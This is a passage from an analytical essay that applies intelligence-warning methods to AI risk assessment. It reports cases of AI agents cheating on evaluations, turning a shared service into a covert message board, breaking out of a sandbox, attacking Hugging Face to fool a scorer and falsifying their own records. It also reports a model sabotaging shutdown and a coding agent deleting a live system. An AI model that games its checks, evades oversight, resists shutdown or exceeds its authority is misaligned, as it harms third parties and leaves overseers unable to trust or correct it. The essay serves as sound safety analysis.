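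METR (2026), a research group that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed about how much the tests of the model's behaviour could detect, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour. METR thought similar misbehaviour might remain undiscovered.

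Passing a test is less reassuring if a dangerous model would probably have passed it too. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a harmless model passes their test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. Intelligence analysts faced the same difficulty when a cloudy photograph showed no field hospitals, because the clouds could have hidden them.

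### GPT-5.6 Sol and three answers to one question

A model can also make a test result hard to interpret by cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden material that contained the expected answer.

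The result depended on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

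METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is sensible, and it resembles what an intelligence analyst does when the photographs are useless and she has to rely on how such crises usually go. But it is much weaker than testing the system directly. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

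Sol's cheating differs from the conscript's trick because it was meant to make Sol look better at the tasks, not worse. A developer worried about hospitals might treat some cheating as evidence of ability, since exploiting a fault that the test's designers missed is a kind of hacking.

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR about incidents inside the company, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A worse tendency might therefore also have come to light. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. Developers most want this result, but METR would find it the hardest to interpret, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection.

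### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's tests of hacking ability in the summer of 2026 included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model using tools and working towards a goal by itself) had to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have, so the results would show the models' full ability. AISI does the same in its hacking tests, for the same reason.

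The testers meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment without open internet access, but the agents could install software through a service that many of them shared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents turned this service into a message board and then used it to reach the internet. The testers had also assumed that the tasks were difficult but possible. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR's investigators found that some agents had been given tasks with no legitimate solution.

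METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, covers the week from 7 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

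Agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but some kept going because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The investigators and OpenAI agree that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the flags were found.

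Wohlstetter's point about opponents guessing at each other's thinking applies here, because the agents misread their examiners, who did not know the agents were studying them.

The agents clearly recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved differently because of it. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The agents were mostly trying to trick a piece of scoring software into giving them higher scores than they had earned, and they weren't hiding an ability from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary published under the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Because the agents were exaggerating their performance, the incident doesn't prove that models now conceal dangerous skills. But a record that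 agents can falsify is worrying whoever they want to mislead.

Some caution about the motive is reasonable. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The evidence for the motive also comes from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

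### Sixty-eight days

An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May. On 19 July, 68 days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led the company to the attack on Hugging Face. Even counting from 8 July, when agents rebuilt the message board, the activity went on for eleven days before the alert. The attack had ended six days before the alert, and Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

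OpenAI had noticed parts of it much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board. They advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which inadvertently wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

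Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That is fair, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the terms used for the army at the border, the late May report was evidence that didn't reach the people who needed it, and the decision of 27 June was a misreading. Neither was quite a failure of imagination, because someone at OpenAI had already seen agents talking to each other. The assumption that closed environments would stay closed was closer to one.

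But the alert of 27 June stands out because of what happened in July. As with Kern and colleagues' cables from Iran, it matters how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff looked into that year and rightly set aside. OpenAI hasn't published that number, so an outsider can't say whether the staff were careless or were applying a rule that usually worked.

### The IST's indicators and warning levels

Some people hope that the methods of intelligence warning could keep such signs from going unused. The IST framework, published five months before the attack, concerns loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this state hypothetical and write that there is not yet hard evidence that it could happen.

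They borrow Grabo's distinction between a listed activity and evidence that it is happening. They define an indicator as a theoretical behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use. For example, "a model might resist being shut down" is an indicator, and an indication of it would be OpenAI's o3 sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs in experiments by Palisade Research.

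The framework has seven indicators. Scheming means secretly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to obey. Deception means creating false beliefs in people. Manipulation includes exploiting vulnerable users and working with other AI systems to get round human control. A model shows self-preservation if it tries to avoid shutdown or correction. Unauthorised resource acquisition includes taking passwords. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a goal that looked right in training but turns out to be wrong elsewhere. The last indicator is drift, a gradual decline in good behaviour after release.

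Indications then feed into a warning level.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
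| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. Their scale separates laboratory incidents from real ones, so it has no obvious place for the Hugging Face incident, which began in a laboratory and spread outside it. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. They coordinated to get around human control and took passwords that weren't theirs, so two indicators occurred together, which suggests level 3. They also harmed a real company and tampered with records, both of which appear under level 4, but the wording of that level doesn't make clear whether meeting one of its conditions is enough. An official with a plan for each level would have had to choose among at least three plans.

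The bigger difficulty is judging how strongly each sign predicts a loss of control. IST gives no false-alarm rates, and nobody can yet say how often these signs precede a real loss of control, because there are no confirmed cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, yet the world's AI systems remain under control by their definition. This hints that false alarms are common. If 40% of models that never cause serious trouble resist shutdown in a test like Palisade's, seeing a model resist raises the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of at most 2.5, even if every dangerous model resists.

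Some of the documented cases also have ordinary explanations. Palisade found that clearer instructions to allow shutdown reduced the sabotage, so the original instructions may have given the models conflicting orders. Some models still sabotaged shutdown under the clearer instructions. IST counts insecure code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of some 7,700 AI-written files. Human programmers also write insecure code, so the figure means little as a warning without a comparable rate for human-written code.

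The list is still useful, because people can use an indicator with no assigned value to decide what to look into, even though they can't use it to judge how alarmed to be when they find it. With the list, OpenAI's staff would have had a reason to treat agents that shared passwords as a different kind of event from a busy server.

### Watching from outside

Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI's discovery, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes see what a developer misses. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) asks whether people could detect loss of control through open-source intelligence, which is gathered from publicly available information. The paper, which included interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigations and AI safety, is dated 23 June, about a fortnight before the attack.

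They consider two kinds of threat. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources on its own. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. In their example of the second, an Amazon coding agent was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They would fund detection of this kind first, because existing systems can already cause it.

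Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that outsiders might look for and rate each on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Conversations that users post online score high on both. So does a mismatch between effort and purpose, such as an agent applying the skills of a state hacking unit to something trivial. Unexpected connections to outside computers would reveal a lot but are hard to see without a regulator's powers. Activity at an inhuman pace would reveal little because it is easy to imitate.

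The events of July showed a clear mismatch between effort and purpose, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to find out how a test was marked. But recognizing the mismatch required seeing both, and Hugging Face could see only a sophisticated intruder in its private systems. It had no way of knowing that the intruder was being tested. The paper's most trusted method, watching traffic to the few companies that run advanced models for others, would probably not have helped either, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers.

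Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detection from public information is partly feasible, but that it can't work in real time or with high confidence on its own, and that companies hold many of the most informative traces. They haven't validated their methods on real cases of loss of control, since nobody has confirmed one. They also mention a project that has collected hundreds of reports of worrying behaviour by AI systems in real use. Having hundreds of reports but no confirmed event is the false alarm problem again, and it is worse here because people mostly post strange conversations.

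### Whether triangulation could replace better tests

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Taha Iqbal draws a more radical lesson from intelligence work. He argues that models are now sophisticated enough to game their tests, so AI assessors should stop trying to improve elicitation or make the tests harder to game. He thinks they should instead use triangulation, which means comparing independent signs that point to the same conclusion. In his view, intelligence agencies have "already solved the problem of denied human capabilities" this way.

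Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. Suppose three checks would each miss a hidden ability 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it in 2.7% of cases. But checks on the same model's behaviour may not be independent. A model that recognises tests might hide the ability from all three, and the chance of missing it would stay close to 30%. Treating these checks as independent would be like an analyst counting three reports of a single military order as separate evidence.

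The agencies' record also makes it hard to believe that they have solved the problem. Several signs wrongly indicated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, partly because they depended on the same unreliable defector. In 2022, the Americans who correctly judged Putin's intentions overestimated his army.

When METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it triangulated from other scores and the general trend. These were useful, but less so than a working test, because the scores came from OpenAI and the trend was about other models. Better elicitation can also provide one of the independent signs that Iqbal wants. If a model fails a task when asked but succeeds after a little extra training, that is strong evidence that it had an ability it wasn't showing, whatever the reason.

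Iqbal cites leading models' scores of 50–70% on a benchmark of software tasks as evidence that a warning failure is already under way, but this is exactly the sort of test he distrusts. Sol's cheating shows that a score can be too high, which weakens the possible reply that a high score is safe to believe because a model that hides its abilities would score too low.

His recommendation that assessors examine what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves is better than the analogy behind it. A model's internal workings are at least partly a separate source of evidence, and intelligence services have never been able to inspect an enemy commander's brain in the same way.

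### An adversary that assessors can copy

Assessors can remove one suspected clue from a test and run the test on the model again, and a single copy has no memory of the earlier runs. Israel could not do this with the Egyptian high command. If it could have made 200 copies of the command, shown half of them an Israeli mobilisation and read everyone's notes, the autumn exercise would not have fooled it for long. Assessors can also read a model's reasoning, whereas human conspirators tend to reveal less of theirs. In July, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then carried on with it.

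AI assessors can even create the adversary they want to detect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Hubinger and others at Anthropic, who trained models to behave deceptively under certain conditions and found that the behaviour survived safety training. Because assessors would know which models were deceptive, they could run their indicators on 50 deceptive models and 50 ordinary ones and count the hits and false alarms, which would fill one of the gaps in the IST framework. The results would be a better start than guessing, but they would describe deception that researchers had put there on purpose, and a model that learned to deceive by itself in training might give different signs.

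These advantages have important limits. IST cites research in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced their answers, though it also cites research suggesting that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is hard enough that they have to reason in writing. Hubinger's group found that safety training sometimes made deceptive models better at recognising tests and hiding what they did.

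Training can also pass on what individual copies forget. The internal model behind most of the July activity was being trained while agents already had a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of its systems became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had rewarded the probing. After OpenAI wiped the board, agents built on that model found another way to make one. OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Flagging the July transcripts in hindsight is easier than catching whatever the next model does, especially if developers train models on the cases the monitor flags.

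For this reason, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders study a developer's internal incidents as well as the finished model, and ask whether its training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. That requires records of what the developer rewarded and penalised during training, and what its staff saw. Outsiders can't get these records by running the model, so they have to ask the developer. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the METR investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

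## The cost of errors, later evidence and who decides

The president's analysts and the hospital assessors will usually end up with a probability. Someone must then decide whether to mobilise the army in the first case, or restrict the model in the second, knowing that either acting or not acting could be a mistake. How sure that person needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

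### How likely is likely enough

Let C_f be the cost of acting needlessly (a false alarm) and C_m the cost of failing to act when the threat is real (a miss). If the probability of the threat is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_f, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when:

*p* > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

C_m is only the extra loss from doing nothing, so it excludes whatever the president would have spent on mobilising anyway. If a miss and a false alarm cause equal losses, she should mobilise only when the probability of an attack is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a miss causes nine times the loss of a false alarm, and to 1% if it causes 99 times the loss.

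With a threshold that low, someone who decides well will still act needlessly most of the time. Suppose an attack is coming in 0.1% of cases, and a warning system detects 90% of real attacks but also raises an alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing is coming. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 90 | 10 |
| No attack coming | 4,995 | 94,905 |

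Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are right. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the president should act whenever the chance that an alarm is right exceeds 1%. She should therefore act on every alarm, even though she would mobilise needlessly about 55 times for each time she was right.

General Israel Tal, deputy chief of staff of Israel's army, made the same argument without algebra in the days before the 1973 war. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he told his superior that if they called up the reserves and he was wrong, they would have wasted money and spoiled some people's holidays, but if he was right and they did nothing, they would face disaster. His argument held even if war was unlikely, as long as it wasn't extremely unlikely. About 600 Israeli soldiers died in the first 30 hours of the war, according to Bar-Joseph's *The 1973 Yom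 Kippur War* (2009).

Officials who wait for certainty in effect set the threshold for acting at 100%. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a meeting where US military planners argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unmistakable sign of war and ended further apart than they began. She wants plans that commanders can start on ambiguous evidence, which seems right whenever missing a real threat would do far more harm than a false alarm.

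The rule gets less useful as C_m becomes very large. In the example above, there is still about a 1 in 9,500 chance of attack when the system raises no alarm. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the president should mobilise even without an alarm, so the warning system wouldn't affect her decision. People who treat an AI catastrophe as almost infinitely bad have the same problem. They would have to judge almost any new model too dangerous to release, however well it did in testing. They may be right about some models, but they can't use test results to decide which ones.

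### The price of a false alarm

Tal's estimate of C_f was probably too low, because a needless mobilisation can also make leaders less willing to believe the next warning. Suppose it adds a 1% chance that they will ignore a real warning later. If a miss costs 99 times as much as the mobilisation itself, this nearly doubles the cost of a false alarm. The threshold for acting then rises from 1% to about 2%, so an alarm that is right 1.8% of the time no longer justifies acting.

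The usual example is Israel in May 1973. In April, Israel's best source in Egypt warned that war would begin in mid-May. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that military intelligence called an attack very unlikely, but the army still called up some reservists and moved a few units forward. No attack came. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, got credit for keeping calm, and afterwards neither the defence minister nor the chief of staff would readily challenge him, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025). On 3 October, three days before the war, Zeira's deputy reminded the prime minister that military intelligence had been right in May.

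He was comparing two quite different situations. By October, Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2. If the May alarm made Israeli leaders discount these figures, it did harm far beyond the expense of the reservists' wages.

AI developers can lose credibility in the same way. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might misuse it. It published the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who think developers exaggerate their models' dangers have cited the episode ever since. Their complaint, like that of the sceptics of Claude Mythos Preview, may be unfair to a later model, but a developer that wants people to take its warnings seriously has to deal with it.

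### Warnings that defeat themselves

A warning can also look like a false alarm because it worked. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) recounts how the Estonian general Martin Herem told his chief of intelligence that "Failure is written into your job description". If the chief warns of war, Estonia will mobilise. If no war follows, people will blame him for the alarm, even if the mobilisation deterred the enemy. They will also blame him if he gives no warning and war comes.

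Half a century later, writers still disagree about whether this happened in May 1973. The answer determines whether the warning was a mistake.

| Why no attack came in May 1973 | What this would say about the warning |
|---|---|
| Israel's preparations deterred Egypt | It was right, and acting on it made it look wrong |
| Negotiations averted the attack | It was right until the diplomats changed the outcome |
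| Syria asked Egypt to wait for new Soviet weapons | It was right about Egypt's intention, and Zeira was right by luck |
| War was never imminent | It was wrong about the date |

A 2012 CIA retrospective gives the second explanation, though it says only that negotiations "seemingly" averted an attack. QOSHE gives the third. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which draws on the minutes of Israeli government and military meetings, argues for the fourth. On its account, Israel's leaders didn't think war was imminent either, and the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The government did order the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer. That deadline turned out to be well timed, but the army failed to act on the order when it mattered.

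Contemporary minutes are better evidence than the memories of generals who spent decades blaming one another. If the article is right, the standard example of a costly false alarm was hardly an alarm. The episode could still have damaged later judgement, since officials in October seem to have believed that military intelligence had passed a test in May. But it is weak evidence that false alarms generally make leaders ignore real ones.

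An AI warning can also partly defeat itself. If a developer restricts a model because it could help criminals attack hospitals, and no such attacks follow, nobody can be sure that the restrictions prevented them. However, assessors can still test what the model can do by putting the unrestricted version on the copied network and seeing whether it takes over the administrator's account.

### Precautions in degrees

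So far the choice has been between acting and not acting, but there are usually cheaper measures in between. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm if released without restrictions. Vetting the customers would cost 5 units and prevent 800 units of harm. Withholding the model would cost 50 and prevent 950. Vetting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.6%. Withholding costs 45 more than vetting and prevents another 150, so it is better than vetting only if the chance exceeds 45 ÷ 150, or 30%. A developer that thinks the chance is 10% should vet its customers, even though the model is probably harmless.

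OpenAI responded roughly this way in the rules it adopted in 2025. A "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High for biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence | Release with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High for hacking, as a precaution | Release with extra safeguards |
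| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical for hacking | A pause in internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 1–3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for hacking | Release in stages, with the full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers |

The stricter controls in August made sense even if OpenAI thought Astra probably fell short of the Critical level. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level, it still released the model, first to selected organisations, and gave the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

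Later evidence suggests that the caution was reasonable. On 28 September, The Next Web reported further AISI tests of a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In a simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary, in internal tests that model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Vetting customers is a poor remedy, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do harm even when the customer is honest.

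These steps delay training and block some customers' legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on hold until 28 August. A hospital's security staff may want Astra to attack their own network so that they can repair it, but the public version will refuse. If criminals already have another model that is nearly as good, the restriction may hurt the hospital more than the criminals.

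Military leaders can also respond in degrees. On 5 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines although his intelligence chief thought war extremely unlikely, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. The chief of staff judged the probability of war better than his intelligence chief, but he overestimated how long the regular army could hold out without the reserves. The defence minister had earlier taken a smaller step, sending a single brigade to the Golan Heights that doubled the number of Israeli tanks there. Brookings credits this step with averting defeat on the Golan.

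An AI developer's partial measures are less likely than an army's to provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. An army that reinforces a border may frighten its neighbour into attacking, but restricting a model doesn't make criminals more determined to attack a hospital. The developer can also soon lift the restriction if it turns out to be unnecessary.

A developer can't start vetting a model's users after publishing its weights. Suppose a developer puts the chance of danger at 0.5%, just below the threshold for vetting, and a month later someone builds a harness that raises it to 10%. If the model still runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can start vetting customers immediately. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it can publish a safer version and ask everyone to switch, but the people it is worried about will keep the old one and can easily copy it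 for others.

Publishing weights can still be reasonable. A hospital might prefer a model it can run privately, so that patient records never leave the building. But the developer gives up the chance to respond to later evidence, and it should weigh that loss before publishing. The loss is largest when the model is new and people are still finding out what it can do.

### Keeping score

Someone who acts on probabilities needs to know whether they are reliable. If events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen half the time, the president will make badly wrong decisions even if she applies the decision rule perfectly.

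Mandel and Barnes (2014) point out in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that intelligence agencies seldom track how accurate their forecasts are. They studied a unit that, unusually, attached numbers to its forecasts. Riehle identifies the unit as the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government assessment office. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from about six years of its reports, and subject experts recorded whether each event had happened.

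The analysts were very accurate but underconfident. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to something that happened or a lower one to something that didn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's well-known study of political experts. But when they said 75%, the event happened more often than that, and when they said 25%, it happened less often. The gap was wider for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found they could remove about two-thirds of the average error by making the numbers more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90%.

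About a fifth of the unit's numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly. Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main results, but accuracy remained very good when they included these forecasts with partial marks. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found that the forecasts had good accuracy but expressed too little confidence. It also found no support for the suspicion that the analysts did well mainly because their questions were easy.

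These results help correct a literature based mostly on disasters, but they are much less informative about surprise attacks. The study's figures imply that the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, whereas surprise attacks are rare. Riehle summarises the analysts' error rates as 5% for missed events and 7% for false alarms. If those rates held for an event with a 0.1% chance of happening, only about 1.3% of their alarms would be right. The unit's scale also had no values between 0 and 10%, so its analysts had no way to tell a president whether the chance of war was above or below 1%.

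Scoring is also limited to the forecasts somebody made. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and, according to Riehle, judged only three to be wrong. But it had completely missed the two largest crises of the period, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. An agency that fails to imagine an event makes no forecast of it, so the failure doesn't lower its score.

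AI assessors get better feedback on most of what they measure. If they predict that a model can't finish a simulated attack, they may learn within hours that they were wrong. After release, developers receive incident reports and can monitor how people use the model. Outside researchers can test the concern behind a precaution months after the developer took it. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating because it worried that the agent might help novices do severe biological harm. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used other models from that summer, found no clear benefit for novices but could not exclude a substantial one. OpenAI may have been too cautious, but its decision could still have been right, just as the president can be right to mobilise against an attack that never comes.

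None of this gives assessors a safe way to learn how often a model would cause a catastrophe. They can count how many simulated hospitals a model takes over, but they can't release a dangerous model 100 times to see how often thousands of people die. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If developers had released 30 models without a catastrophe, and each had carried the same independent risk, the record would be compatible with a risk of almost 10% per release. Models also differ, so 30 uneventful releases of weaker models are little evidence about one that can do something new.

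Assessors therefore have to rely on lesser incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and on models of how harm might happen. Intelligence analysts are in a similar position with nuclear war, though they have seen many conventional wars begin.

### Who sets the threshold

In most governments, intelligence analysts inform the leaders who decide whether to mobilise. Those leaders have to weigh the consequences and answer for the result. The separation is meant to protect the analysts' judgement, since an analyst who doesn't command the army has less reason to see threats that would justify expanding it.

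However, policymakers may not see a warning, or may not want to believe it. In a 2015 survey that Riehle describes, only 15% of the policymakers who responded said they had seen a report from the US Office of Naval Intelligence. The 1990 estimate that correctly forecast Yugoslavia's collapse went to two senior officials who considered themselves experts on the country and didn't want to believe it. Formally separating analysts from leaders doesn't guarantee independent thinking either. Brookings argues that Israel's analysts and leaders in 1973 shared assumptions and kept confirming them to one another.

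An AI developer often builds the model, tests it and decides whether to release it. Its assessors can talk directly to the people who trained the model, look at training records that outsiders never see, and ask for another week of tests. If they find something alarming, the company can stop the release the same day, whereas an intelligence agency can't cancel another country's invasion. This arrangement can still fail, as it did when OpenAI leaders had not heard about the agents' message board, but it should be much faster than sending a report to another branch of government.

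The developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm but only a little of the harm from a miss. If it delays a harmless model, it loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, but if it releases a dangerous one, most of the damage falls on hospitals and their patients. Suppose that a miss does society 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Its own threshold would then be about 17% instead of 1%. It could run excellent tests, report them honestly and still release models that the public would want it to hold back.

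A president doesn't weigh the consequences of error neutrally either, since mobilising for nothing is embarrassing and may lose her an election. But the people who would suffer from an invasion are her voters, which brings her interests somewhat closer to theirs, whereas a patient in another country has no vote on who runs OpenAI.

Commercial interest clearly doesn't determine every decision. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although it had planned to release it in October, and it rated earlier models as High without proof. A company's wish to show customers how powerful its models are might explain a High rating, but it is a poor explanation for giving up a release. A better reason for concern is that outsiders see the releases a company stops much more easily than the worries it persuades itself to dismiss.

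In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to allowing this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see training records and internal incidents, which is much of what METR wants outsiders to study. They would have nearly the same access as the developer, but no direct stake in its sales.

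Their independence would depend on the details. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, as METR needed for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, may be slower to challenge the company. She may also become less critical after a year of working alongside the staff, or if the company can decide not to renew the contract. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome, which is also when outside scrutiny is most useful.

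Illinois' audit law is stronger in that respect, because a legal duty doesn't lapse when a competitor gets ahead. But audits have familiar weaknesses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. An auditor may also confirm that a company followed its own procedures without asking whether the threshold in them was sensible, so a developer with a threshold of 17% could pass every year.

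Even with embedded evaluators and auditors, the developer still decides whether to release a model. If an evaluator thinks the chance of serious harm is 5% and the company's leaders accept the figure but release the model anyway, more access won't help her. She needs to be able to tell someone outside the company who has the power to stop the release. Otherwise she is in much the same position as the analysts who forecast the collapse of Yugoslavia and were ignored by officials. Unlike those officials, the company's leaders also have a financial interest in going ahead.

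## Remedies for failures of imagination and whether they work for AI

An evaluator can tell a company's leaders that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm only if somebody has thought of the harm. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in 2002 to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001, didn't want agencies to rely on luck to think of threats. Chapter 11 of its report, *Foresight—and Hindsight*, calls for a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

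### What the Commission proposed

The Commission blamed failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination. Its main example of a failure of imagination is the use of aircraft as weapons, although it also called that possibility "imaginable, and imagined". In 1995, a plotter told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In 1998, US agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but they couldn't corroborate the report. A year later, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things Osama bin Laden might try, but judged it unlikely.

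What nobody did was work the idea through. The Commission describes four steps common to the methods that US analysts had developed since Pearl Harbor, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences that would deflect the most dangerous attacks, or at least give earlier warning of them.

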